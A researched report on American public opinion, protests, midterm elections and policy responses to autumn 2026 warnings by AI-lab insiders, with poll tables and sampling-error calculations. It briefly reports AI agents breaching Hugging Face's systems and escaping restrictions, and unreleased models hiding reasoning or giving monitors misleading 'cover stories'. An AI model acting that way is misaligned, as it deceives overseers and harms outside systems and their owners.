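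On October 1, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." The three deny wrongdoing and say they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been a contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations.

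OpenAI repeated its accusation without publishing evidence, according to Koch, and outsiders can't tell who is right. If the researchers' account is accurate, they revealed how OpenAI treats staff who talk to evaluators, which the public had no other way to learn. That is information about the company's conduct, like the exit agreements of 2024, and is of little help in judging how dangerous the models are.

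The last episode came on November 24, when Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that some of these models hid their reasoning or gave human monitors a misleading "cover story." Some insiders wanted to stop training new models altogether. In their replies, neither company disputed the employees' fears. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost.

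This report is closer to a disclosure than Coxon's posts, because outsiders cannot see an unreleased model misbehave. But its sources were anonymous and supplied no documents. The public also already knew how powerful such models were, since Anthropic had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

| Date in 2026 | What came out | Who revealed it | Hidden facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents had reached Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes |
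| September 4–25 | Incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US agencies | Outside investigators and the press | Yes |
| September 8 | Coxon's warning, with two colleagues' support | Named insiders | Almost none |
| October 1 | OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers | The press and the researchers | Some, but the two sides disagree |
| November 24 | Staff fears about unreleased models | Anonymous sources | Some, but readers can't check them |

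### Opinion had already soured

Several pollsters found Americans growing more negative about AI well before Coxon resigned. Quinnipiac recorded an 11-point rise in pessimism about AI in daily life between April 2025 and March 2026. Gallup found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in May 2026, back to roughly its 2023 level of 40%.

AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) describes a poll of 1,036 adults conducted between July 29 and August 10. 52% expected AI to do more to hurt society than to help it, up from 44% in 2025, while the share expecting it to do more to help fell from 22% to 14%. The poll followed the news about Hugging Face, so the summer incidents may have contributed to the rise, but they can't explain the earlier changes that Quinnipiac and Gallup found.

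Answers to two other questions did not become more negative. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. According to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), 52% were more concerned than excited in late June, the same share as in August 2023. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about AI's likely impact on the United States over the next 10 years. In February and March, 42% expected a negative impact, compared with 39% in June and July.

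Fear of a catastrophe wasn't new either. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) appeared more than three years before Coxon's warning. In Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), 67% expected AI to have consequences that people couldn't control, and 68% wanted the government to regulate it for public safety.

The most useful baseline for September is a question Ipsos has asked for Reuters since March 2026 about AI's impact on society today. Respondents choose an answer from "very positive" to "very negative," with "mix of positive and negative" in the middle. Ipsos (2026) found that 35% of 1,271 adults interviewed on May 15–18 chose one of the two negative answers. On July 24–26, Ipsos (2026) found that 34% of 1,248 adults did. The Hugging Face attack was already in the news by then, but it hadn't visibly changed the answers.

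### What pollsters found in September and October

Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) covers a poll of 1,277 adults on September 17–20, starting nine days after Coxon resigned. In the poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact, up from 36% in August, and 11% said its impact was positive. The article describes everyone else as unsure or not answering, which is probably a mistake. In the May and July polls, more than half of respondents said the impact was a mix of good and bad, and only 2% skipped the question, so roughly half of Americans most likely still held that view in September.

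In the same poll, 69% said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and stronger oversight. That is a large audience for a technology story, though the figure doesn't show how many had heard of Coxon. Fifty-five percent thought slowing development was a good thing, and 13% thought it was a bad thing. When asked to choose, 73% put safe and responsible development ahead of keeping a lead over other countries.

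The other poll that repeated an earlier question found no rise in the share of people expecting harm from AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm. In a March telephone survey of 1,397 adults, the figures were 55% and 34%. Quinnipiac described opinion as "little changed."

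But Quinnipiac also found that 38% of people were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. Still, more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%), the danger Coxon and his colleagues had stressed.

Other September polls covered catastrophe and the pace of development more directly. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, summarizes a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were almost certain it could. Only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. Some skeptics say that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products seem powerful, and Coxon had denied that his own posts were a "marketing stunt."

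CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same of protecting workers.

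In October, Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. A third saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% for AI eliminating many jobs.

Much of the apparent steep rise in alarm across these polls comes from differences in the questions. Ipsos found 39% negative about AI's effect on society in September and 57% in October, largely because the October question offered no middle answer. The share who fear extinction also depends on the wording: it is 73% if "somewhat concerned" counts, about two-thirds if a "moderate" chance counts, and 33% if only a "high risk" does. The 61% from 2023 isn't comparable with the 73% from 2026 either, because the 2023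 poll asked whether AI could threaten civilization, while the 2026 poll asked whether people were concerned.

Poll results also depend on how pollsters recruit respondents. Roser excluded polls that let anyone sign up, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. The surveys by Quinnipiac, AP-NORC and Ipsos all used random samples.

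Pollsters have asked the remaining six questions more than once in a comparable form, and only two have a published result from after Coxon's warning.

| Answer | Before September 2026 | After Coxon's warning |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society today (Reuters/Ipsos) | 35% in May, 34% in July, 36% in August | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% |
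| AI will do more to hurt society than help it (AP-NORC) | 44% in 2025, 52% in July–August 2026 | — |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% in 2025, 39% in May 2026 | — |
| AI will have a negative impact on the US over 10 years (Annenberg) | 42% in February–March, 39% in June–July 2026 | — |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 51% in August 2024, 52% in June 2026 | — |

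### Could the three-point rise be chance?

A poll of 1,277 people gives a slightly different answer each time, even if nobody changes their mind. The standard error measures the typical size of that random variation. For the difference between two separate polls, it is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people interviewed. If August's poll was the same size as September's, then

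SE = √[(0.36 × 0.64)/1,277 + (0.39 × 0.61)/1,277] ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. The three-point rise is therefore about 1.6 standard errors. If opinion hadn't changed at all, a gap at least that wide in one direction or the other would appear about 12% of the time. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven.

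However, the August poll may have been larger. Reuters doesn't give its sample size, but Ipsos (2026) interviewed 4,505 adults for a Reuters poll between July 29 and August 3. Ipsos' summary of that poll doesn't mention the AI question, so the 36% may have come from a different survey. If it came from the 4,505-person poll, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points, and the rise is almost exactly at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

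| September's 39% compared with | Rise (points) | Standard error (points) | Rise ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, if 1,277 people took part | 3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| August, if 4,505 people took part | 3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| July (1,248 people) | 5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| May (1,271 people) | 4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The comparison with July exaggerates any change, even though it looks the most convincing, because July had the lowest of these results and September the highest. Ipsos also weights its samples to match the population, which makes the standard errors about 3% larger. Published percentages are rounded to whole numbers, so a reported rise of three points could be anything between two and four.

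The results suggest that opinion worsened somewhat between the early summer and mid-September, probably by around four points. It is much less clear whether it jumped after August. The May, July and August results show no strong upward trend that would have taken the figure to 39% anyway, but one poll after the event isn't enough to distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one.

Even if the September jump was real, Coxon wouldn't have caused all of it. The weeks between the August and September polls also brought the report about the German-language wiki and calls for a slowdown from Pachocki and Amodei. An election campaign was under way, and data centers had become an issue in it. Coxon could account for most of a four-point change or almost none of it.

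### No effect, a ceiling or a change these questions miss

Quinnipiac's result is the best evidence that the warnings did little. But if the September sample was about as large as March's, sampling error could easily have hidden a rise of a point or two. The two polls were also six months apart, so an increase over the summer could have offset a decline in the spring.

The bigger problem is that neither repeated question was about superintelligence, which is what Coxon warned of. Reuters and Ipsos ask about AI's impact on society today, and Quinnipiac asks about people's day-to-day lives. Someone could believe his posts and still say that AI helps them day to day. People do seem to judge AI's effect on society separately from its effect on themselves. In the October poll that ABC News reported, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. A warning about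 superintelligence might therefore change answers about society more than answers about daily life. The small rise in one poll and the flat result in the other fit that pattern, though two polls are too few to establish it.

A ceiling effect doesn't explain the flat result, because nearly half of Quinnipiac's respondents hadn't said that AI would do more harm than good in their lives and could still have changed their answers. A ceiling effect is a better explanation for questions about rules. In September, 91% told Quinnipiac that guardrails for AI were important, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. If support was near those levels in August, no warning could have raised it much.

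Fear of extinction had more room to grow. Only about a quarter of Americans weren't concerned about human survival, but nearly half of those who were concerned said they were "somewhat" rather than "very" concerned.

Another possibility is that the warnings changed how urgently people wanted action, without making many more of them dislike AI. In September, Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do. 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% preferred slowing down. In Politico's September poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause. The gap between 30% and 48% is probably due more to the choices offered than to real disagreement, since many people who would accept a pause seem to prefer a slowdown when that is an option. The CBS result suggests the same.

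We have no poll from the summer that asked the same question about pausing or slowing AI, so we can't tell whether demand for a slowdown grew in September or pollsters had just started asking about it. Large majorities already wanted regulation a year earlier, and in March Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

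A change in how important people consider AI would be just as easy to miss. Ipsos asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, but in May its list of answers didn't include AI. Anyone who had come to see AI as the top problem would have had to choose "other," which drew 8%, or a related concern such as jobs.

Several weeks of bad news, including Coxon's warning, probably made general views of AI slightly worse, on top of a larger decline over the previous year. The news could plausibly also have changed what people wanted done about AI, which would matter more politically, but nobody seems to have measured this properly.

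### After mid-October, and in other countries

None of this shows whether the September rise lasted. The latest survey in Roser's mid-November comparison of recent high-quality surveys finished on October 13. Neither Reuters and Ipsos nor Quinnipiac appears to have published a newer result for its repeated question by early December. If opinion turned as slowly as it did after Snowden's leak, the change wouldn't be visible until the spring of 2027.

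We can learn even less from polls about the two later episodes. AP-NORC finished its September interviews three days before OpenAI dismissed the researchers. The October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post came after the dismissals, but there is no earlier result for the same question, so we can't use it to measure change. Staff voiced their fears on November 24, after all of these surveys.

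Evidence from outside the United States also stops before September. In Britain, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 people on April 16–29. Of those surveyed, 41% said they were afraid of AI, 24% thought it was positive for humanity, and 66% wanted close regulation of AI companies even if that slowed development. This was the first round of a regular survey, so the next one could show whether the autumn's news affected British opinion.

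Australia has two rounds of polling, both from before the warnings. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found in February that almost two-thirds of Australians thought AI was moving too fast, about the same share as six months earlier, and that 46% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The group campaigns for regulation, so its wording deserves some caution. But the near two-thirds share is close to the 64% of Americans who told AP-NORC in September that AI was developing too fast, and Australians had reached that level seven months before Coxon resigned.

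## What people and politicians did after the autumn 2026 warnings

Americans kept installing AI apps after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, and the protests that followed were tiny. Voters in dozens of places blocked data centers in November, but that fight had started well before he spoke. Members of Congress reacted faster than the public, with dozens calling for action within three days, but by early December Congress hadn't passed a law to regulate frontier AI.

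### AI apps after September 8

Meta launched an AI app called Muse at about the time Coxon resigned. *Meta's Muse app tops 10 million US downloads in 40 days* (Mendes, 2026) cites a Sensor Tower estimate that only 11 other apps had reached 10 million US downloads that quickly since the firm's records began in October 2015. ChatGPT's app had 3.7 million US downloads in its first 40 days, and Claude's had 200,000. The comparison favors Muse because Meta advertised it heavily and ChatGPT already had a popular website when its app came out. Still, Muse's success is hard to reconcile with a broad public turn away from AI.

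ChatGPT earned more than any other app in the world between July and September, passing TikTok for the first time, and Claude rose two places to eighth, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by 吳 (2026) in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰*. Revenue from generative AI apps as a whole roughly doubled.

But some users could have left without a visible effect on these figures. If a boycott had cut ChatGPT's app revenue by 10% from September 8, when Coxon's posts appeared, it would have affected only 23 of the quarter's 92 days and lowered the quarterly total by about 2.5%. That would be easy to miss in a market that was doubling. Cancellations also take time to reduce revenue, since monthly subscribers have already paid for the month.

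Downloads are even less informative, because they don't measure how many people stopped using an app. Some of those who stopped may have switched to another AI app. Coxon had accused OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Meta, so someone who deleted ChatGPT because of him could be counted among Muse's 10 million downloads.

Quarterly rankings can't rule out a modest drop in the use of ChatGPT or Claude. Such a drop would show up in daily uninstalls and daily user counts, the figures that revealed the ChatGPT boycott in March. A large boycott seems unlikely because Coxon's readers, unlike the March boycotters, had no obvious rival to reward.

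### Small protests before and after the warnings

The most confrontational protest of the period took place on August 10, four weeks before Coxon resigned, when more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. They stayed for two hours, and police arrested 13 of them, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*. The climate group Sunrise Movement organized the sit-in with QuitGPT, the campaign behind the spring boycott, and called it one of many actions that month in more than 20 states. In the remarks Wilkins quotes, one of the student organizers worried about jobs, drinking water and Big Tech's money in elections but didn't mention superintelligence.

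The warnings gave organizers better material but apparently didn't draw bigger crowds. On September 17, nine days after Coxon's posts, about two dozen people joined a "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

Irreplaceable, a new nonprofit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions, launched in August and called a national walkout for October 20 to demand a freeze on AI development. Its sign-up page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, quoted Coxon, his former colleague Evan Hubinger, and Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who had written two days after Coxon that AI "might kill everyone and we need to slow down." The page listed 18 partner groups, including National Nurses United, Public Citizen and the Women's March. The organizers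 modeled the walkout on the nuclear freeze rally of June 1982, which by their count brought a million people to Central Park.

About two dozen people came to OpenAI's San Francisco office. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that activists also rallied across 50 cities and college campuses, including in Los Angeles, New York and Florida. Counts from those places are hard to find, and some of the rallies may have been much larger. Two days beforehand, Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) described plans for a mass walkout in the Boston area, and it is easier to gather a crowd on a campus on a Tuesday than at an office in San Francisco's Bayview district. If every site had matched San Francisco, the national total would have been about 1,200, fewer than marched in Washington against NSA surveillance in 2013.

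A lack of organizers doesn't fully explain the low turnout in San Francisco. Irreplaceable had partners that could ask their members to come, though six weeks is a short time to organize a national protest, and a group can lend its name without doing much recruiting. The protesters who came also had mixed motives. One sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers," a complaint unrelated to Coxon.

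Easier actions may have attracted more people, as they did after Snowden's leak, but the organizers didn't display figures that would confirm this. Irreplaceable asked visitors to its page to sign a petition but showed no running total. 5 Calls, a website that helps Americans phone their representatives, put federal AI regulation near the top of its list of issues in September and gave callers a script, *Demand Federal Regulation of AI*. The page doesn't show how many people used it, and it doesn't name Coxon. It cites warnings by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, along with the incidents in which AI agents escaped their restrictions. Campaigners evidently thought the executives' fears would persuade people at least as well as an unknown researcher's.

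### Money for and against regulation

Campaign donations shifted against the AI industry's main political group, although the autumn warnings could have caused only part of this shift. The group, Leading the Future, was a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections) launched in August 2025 to discourage AI regulation, with more than $100 million in promised backing. Its best-known supporters were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

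*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million by mid-October 2026 and was struggling. The PAC reported no new donations for the quarter ending September 30. Three-quarters of that period came before Coxon resigned, so its donors had apparently lost interest over the summer. Conway's spokesman said the investor regretted donating. Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation at the end of September, after OpenAI employees objected.

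Supporters of regulation were raising money at the same time. One new group, Guardrails Alliance, announced $1.65 million in donations, and another, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave $3 million to a group supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047.

We can learn little about ordinary Americans from these sums. A few million dollars can come from a handful of AI company employees, and Hashim and Irwin say that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were among the donors. Thousands of small donations after September 8 would be better evidence of mobilization, but none of the totals count those separately.

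AI and cryptocurrency groups were on the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the November 3 election. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combines the two industries' spending, so AI's share can't be isolated. The groups could still claim many victories because most of the races they entered were for safe seats, as *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) explains in more detail.

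The AI groups' biggest bet of the general election was on Republican Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who received $4.5 million from the industry and lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, ran ads calling Graham "Data Center Darline." Public First, which opposes the AI groups, called the national results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts."

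Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) suggests that politicians lost their seats because they supported AI. The magazine had rated every member of Congress from "AI Skeptic" to "AI Booster," and 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose were boosters. This is weak evidence without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters. If that share was also around 87%, boosters were no more likely to lose than other Republicans. Republicans had other reasons to lose, too. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that President Trump's approval rating had dropped to 32% in September and that Democrats won control of Congress.

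### Did AI decide how people voted?

Pollsters' figures ranged from 1% of voters to more than half. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) covers two of the polls taken before the election, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) discusses one by NBC News. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports the exit-poll result. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) gives the lowest figure, quoting Brent Buchanan, whose Republican firm Cygnal polled voters after the election.

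| Poll | What people were answering | AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Exit polls, November 3 | Were data centers a major factor in your vote? | Over 50% |
| AP-NORC, October 8–12 | Which issues are among the most important to your vote? | 35% (AI) |
| Gallup, October 1–19 | Is data center construction extremely important to your vote? | 30% |
| NBC News, October | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% (data centers) |
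| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote? | 1% (AI) |

Most of the gap comes from how many issues people could choose. A voter can call data centers a major factor and say the same of gas prices, health care and the war with Iran. When pollsters make people pick one issue, almost nobody picks AI. AP-NORC's poll let people choose several issues, and 85% picked the economy. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's top issue and three in ten named the state of democracy.

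But asking voters for a single issue probably understates AI's influence. *Reason* points out that voters' main complaint about data centers was higher electricity bills, and someone with that complaint could easily have told NBC that the cost of living was the top issue. The 3% was also a big increase from 2024, when hardly anyone would have given that answer. In April 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

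It's less clear that the issue changed who won. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026) reports that an exit poll commissioned by Climate Power, an advocacy group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage over Republicans on data centers among battleground voters. But voters can prefer a party's position on an issue without basing their vote on it. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area and still voted Republican. Democrats who featured data centers in their ads also tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason suggests that candidates in both parties had turned against data centers, so the ads no longer set Democrats apart. Democrats in harder races may also have been more likely to run such ads.

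The governors' races don't settle the question either. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, ending long Republican control. But Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had also become more skeptical of data centers before he lost, as had Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, who won.

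### Forty of 41 local votes

The clearest collective action against the AI industry took place in local elections. On November 3, voters decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposed review requirement. At a panel covered by Mills, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that Democratic and Republican areas voted much the same way.

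Opposition to data centers began before the warnings from Coxon and his colleagues. On August 27, Levy (2026) wrote in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* that the opposition had already transformed the midterms. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that opposition rose from 49% in a poll early in the year to 61% by the summer. In May, Gallup found that about seven in ten Americans opposed a data center in their own community, and Quinnipiac found 72% in late September. The pollsters may have worded the question differently, but there is no sign of a jump after the warnings.

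The warnings might still have hardened people's views. Persily thought wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centers, and public warnings from AI executives had added to that anxiety. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was slipping out of their control. Someone who felt that way could have absorbed Coxon's message without remembering his name, and no poll would detect that effect.

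A vote on a data center also gave people a way to act, which the warnings did not. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University told EconoTimes that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address." People could stop a building in their town by voting, whereas stopping two companies from racing to superintelligence would require Congress or an international agreement.

The issue Coxon raised reached at least one major campaign. In October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and on systems that improve themselves, and described AI as "the existential crisis of our time." His position was much closer to the insiders' warnings than an argument about electricity bills would be.

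### Congress and the White House

Members of Congress started responding to Coxon almost at once. By September 11, dozens had called for urgent action, mostly Democrats but also a few Republicans, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan committee on AI. Others promoted ideas they already had. Ted Lieu pushed his bill for an AI "kill switch," which House members had unveiled in July after the attack on Hugging Face. Bernie Sanders promised legislation to pause advanced AI. On September 3, before Coxon resigned, he had called it irresponsible to let the companies make their products more advanced.

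Some Democrats were unmoved. One senior committee member told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually hurt their own credibility. Many others talked about AI as something to take up in 2027, if they won a majority. The House had only four working days left before the election.

Republican leaders resisted pressure to act. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against racing into an emergency session, saying it would make the United States lose to China. On September 14, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT."

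Fifteen days later Trump signed a voluntary accord with AI companies, whose leaders had been asking for cooperation on safety since mid-September. Because it was voluntary, he could sign it without giving up his opposition to regulation. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, first met in October. It commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity and biology and of losing control of models, and asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had renegotiated OpenAI's contract in March, to set up an incident reporting system. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

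By early December, Congress had three major AI proposals to consider, and Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and sets no binding federal safety standards. All three are far more ambitious than the whistleblower bill that has been in committee since May 2025, but only one Republican is known to support any of them, and that support is for the SAFE AI Act draft.

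State politicians also acted. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to make AI companies more transparent and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. They modeled the case on New Mexico's successful suit against Meta, so it concerned harm to children rather than the dangers Coxon had described.

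### Researchers' leverage over their employers

OpenAI's support for those state bills was a change of course. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that some of its researchers say they helped move the company from fighting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. They also helped stop Brockman's $25 million donation. An unnamed source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington.

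They have this power because they are hard to replace. Competition for the best AI researchers had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that AI chief executives have to take safety seriously and embrace regulation to keep their top people. A user who cancels a $20 subscription doesn't have the same leverage over a lab.

The researchers may be overestimating their own influence, as people tend to do. OpenAI told Curi that its policy positions ultimately came from what it was seeing in its own technology. That explanation is just as self-serving, but it isn't absurd, since the company's models had attacked Hugging Face in July. The best evidence for the researchers' account is that Brockman dropped a donation after employees objected to it. Journalists helped too, and Hashim and Irwin acknowledge that their own publication's reporting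 may have added to the staff's anger.

Employees were also limited in what they could do. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers the day after news of Brockman's decision came out, though for allegedly mishandling information rather than for their politics.

### Did public worry give politicians cover?

Politicians and executives may have supported regulation because a worried public made it safe to do so. Another possibility is that insiders, executives and lawmakers acted for their own reasons and would have done much the same if most people had been indifferent.

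The events of early September fit the second explanation better. Dozens of lawmakers had spoken up by September 11, six days before Reuters and Ipsos began interviewing for their September poll. None of the members Solender quotes mentioned calls or letters from voters. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, argued instead that "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated." Inside OpenAI, the pressure came from staff. This indirect route to policy worked within days.

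Lawmakers could tell without a new poll that people were uneasy about AI, since large majorities had favored regulation for at least a year and voters had turned against data centers over the summer. Politicians seldom admit to following public opinion, so their silence about it is little evidence that it didn't influence them. Sources close to the companies told Curi that as the political backlash grew, executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it.

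Sledge (2026) also reports, in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that AI super PACs changed tactics when they met opposition from both parties. Leading the Future, which was founded to discourage regulation, even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican co-sponsor of the kill switch bill. This suggests that voters cared, because a group with over $20 million in the bank wouldn't otherwise have needed to support him.

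Earlier years suggest that neither public concern nor insider warnings are enough alone. Public support for regulation produced no federal law in 2025. The "Right to Warn" letter came out in 2024, when AI was barely an election issue, and led to little more than letters from a few lawmakers and some help in passing a state law. By September 2026, both insiders and the public were alarmed. There had also been real incidents, and models were much more capable, so we can't be sure that the combination made the difference. But it seems more likely that public concern made the insiders' warnings harder for politicians to ignore than that either worked alone.

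Johnson's choices that month show that the public can get more by organizing than by worrying. He refused to hurry on AI safety despite the warnings and the polls. But he scheduled a vote on a data center bill, with voters packing local meetings about the facilities and an election weeks away. The concession was small, since according to 5 Calls the House bill only asked state regulators to consider making data centers cover their own grid costs.

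## How news attention and party loyalty shape the response

News about a disclosure usually fades within weeks, while Congress often takes years to pass a law. People who want to turn public concern into pressure therefore have to act fast or keep the story in the news. Party loyalty can also cancel out a shift in opinion, as it did when Republicans and Democrats switched positions on surveillance after 2006.

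### Why public attention rises and falls

Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American interest in most major domestic problems follows an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. Some experts and interest groups worry, but most people haven't noticed the problem.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which also expects a quick solution.
3. People gradually realize that a solution would cost a lot, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem.
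4. Interest declines as people get discouraged or bored, or avoid thinking about something frightening. Another problem takes over the news.
5. The problem attracts only occasional bursts of interest, but agencies and programs that date from the peak often keep working.

The last stage matters for judging disclosures because brief attention can have a lasting effect if it produces a law. The USA Freedom Act still limited the NSA after most people had stopped following the Snowden story.

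Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if it hurt only a minority, was caused by arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and wasn't exciting in itself. AI fits the first two conditions fairly well, because most Americans haven't suffered serious harm from it and many use it. But it fits the third badly, since new models and incidents keep making news. Interest in AI could therefore revive repeatedly, even if interest in any one warning fades as Downs described. Critics of Downs have also pointed out that new institutions and links to other issues can sustain attention.

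The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls the dramatic events that start such cycles "focusing events." A focusing event is sudden and uncommon, causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it examined changed which issues dominated debate in their policy area. They could also mobilize interest groups, which then tried to widen the debate or contain it. For example, Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for more than a decade before the Exxon Valdez spill of March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after it.

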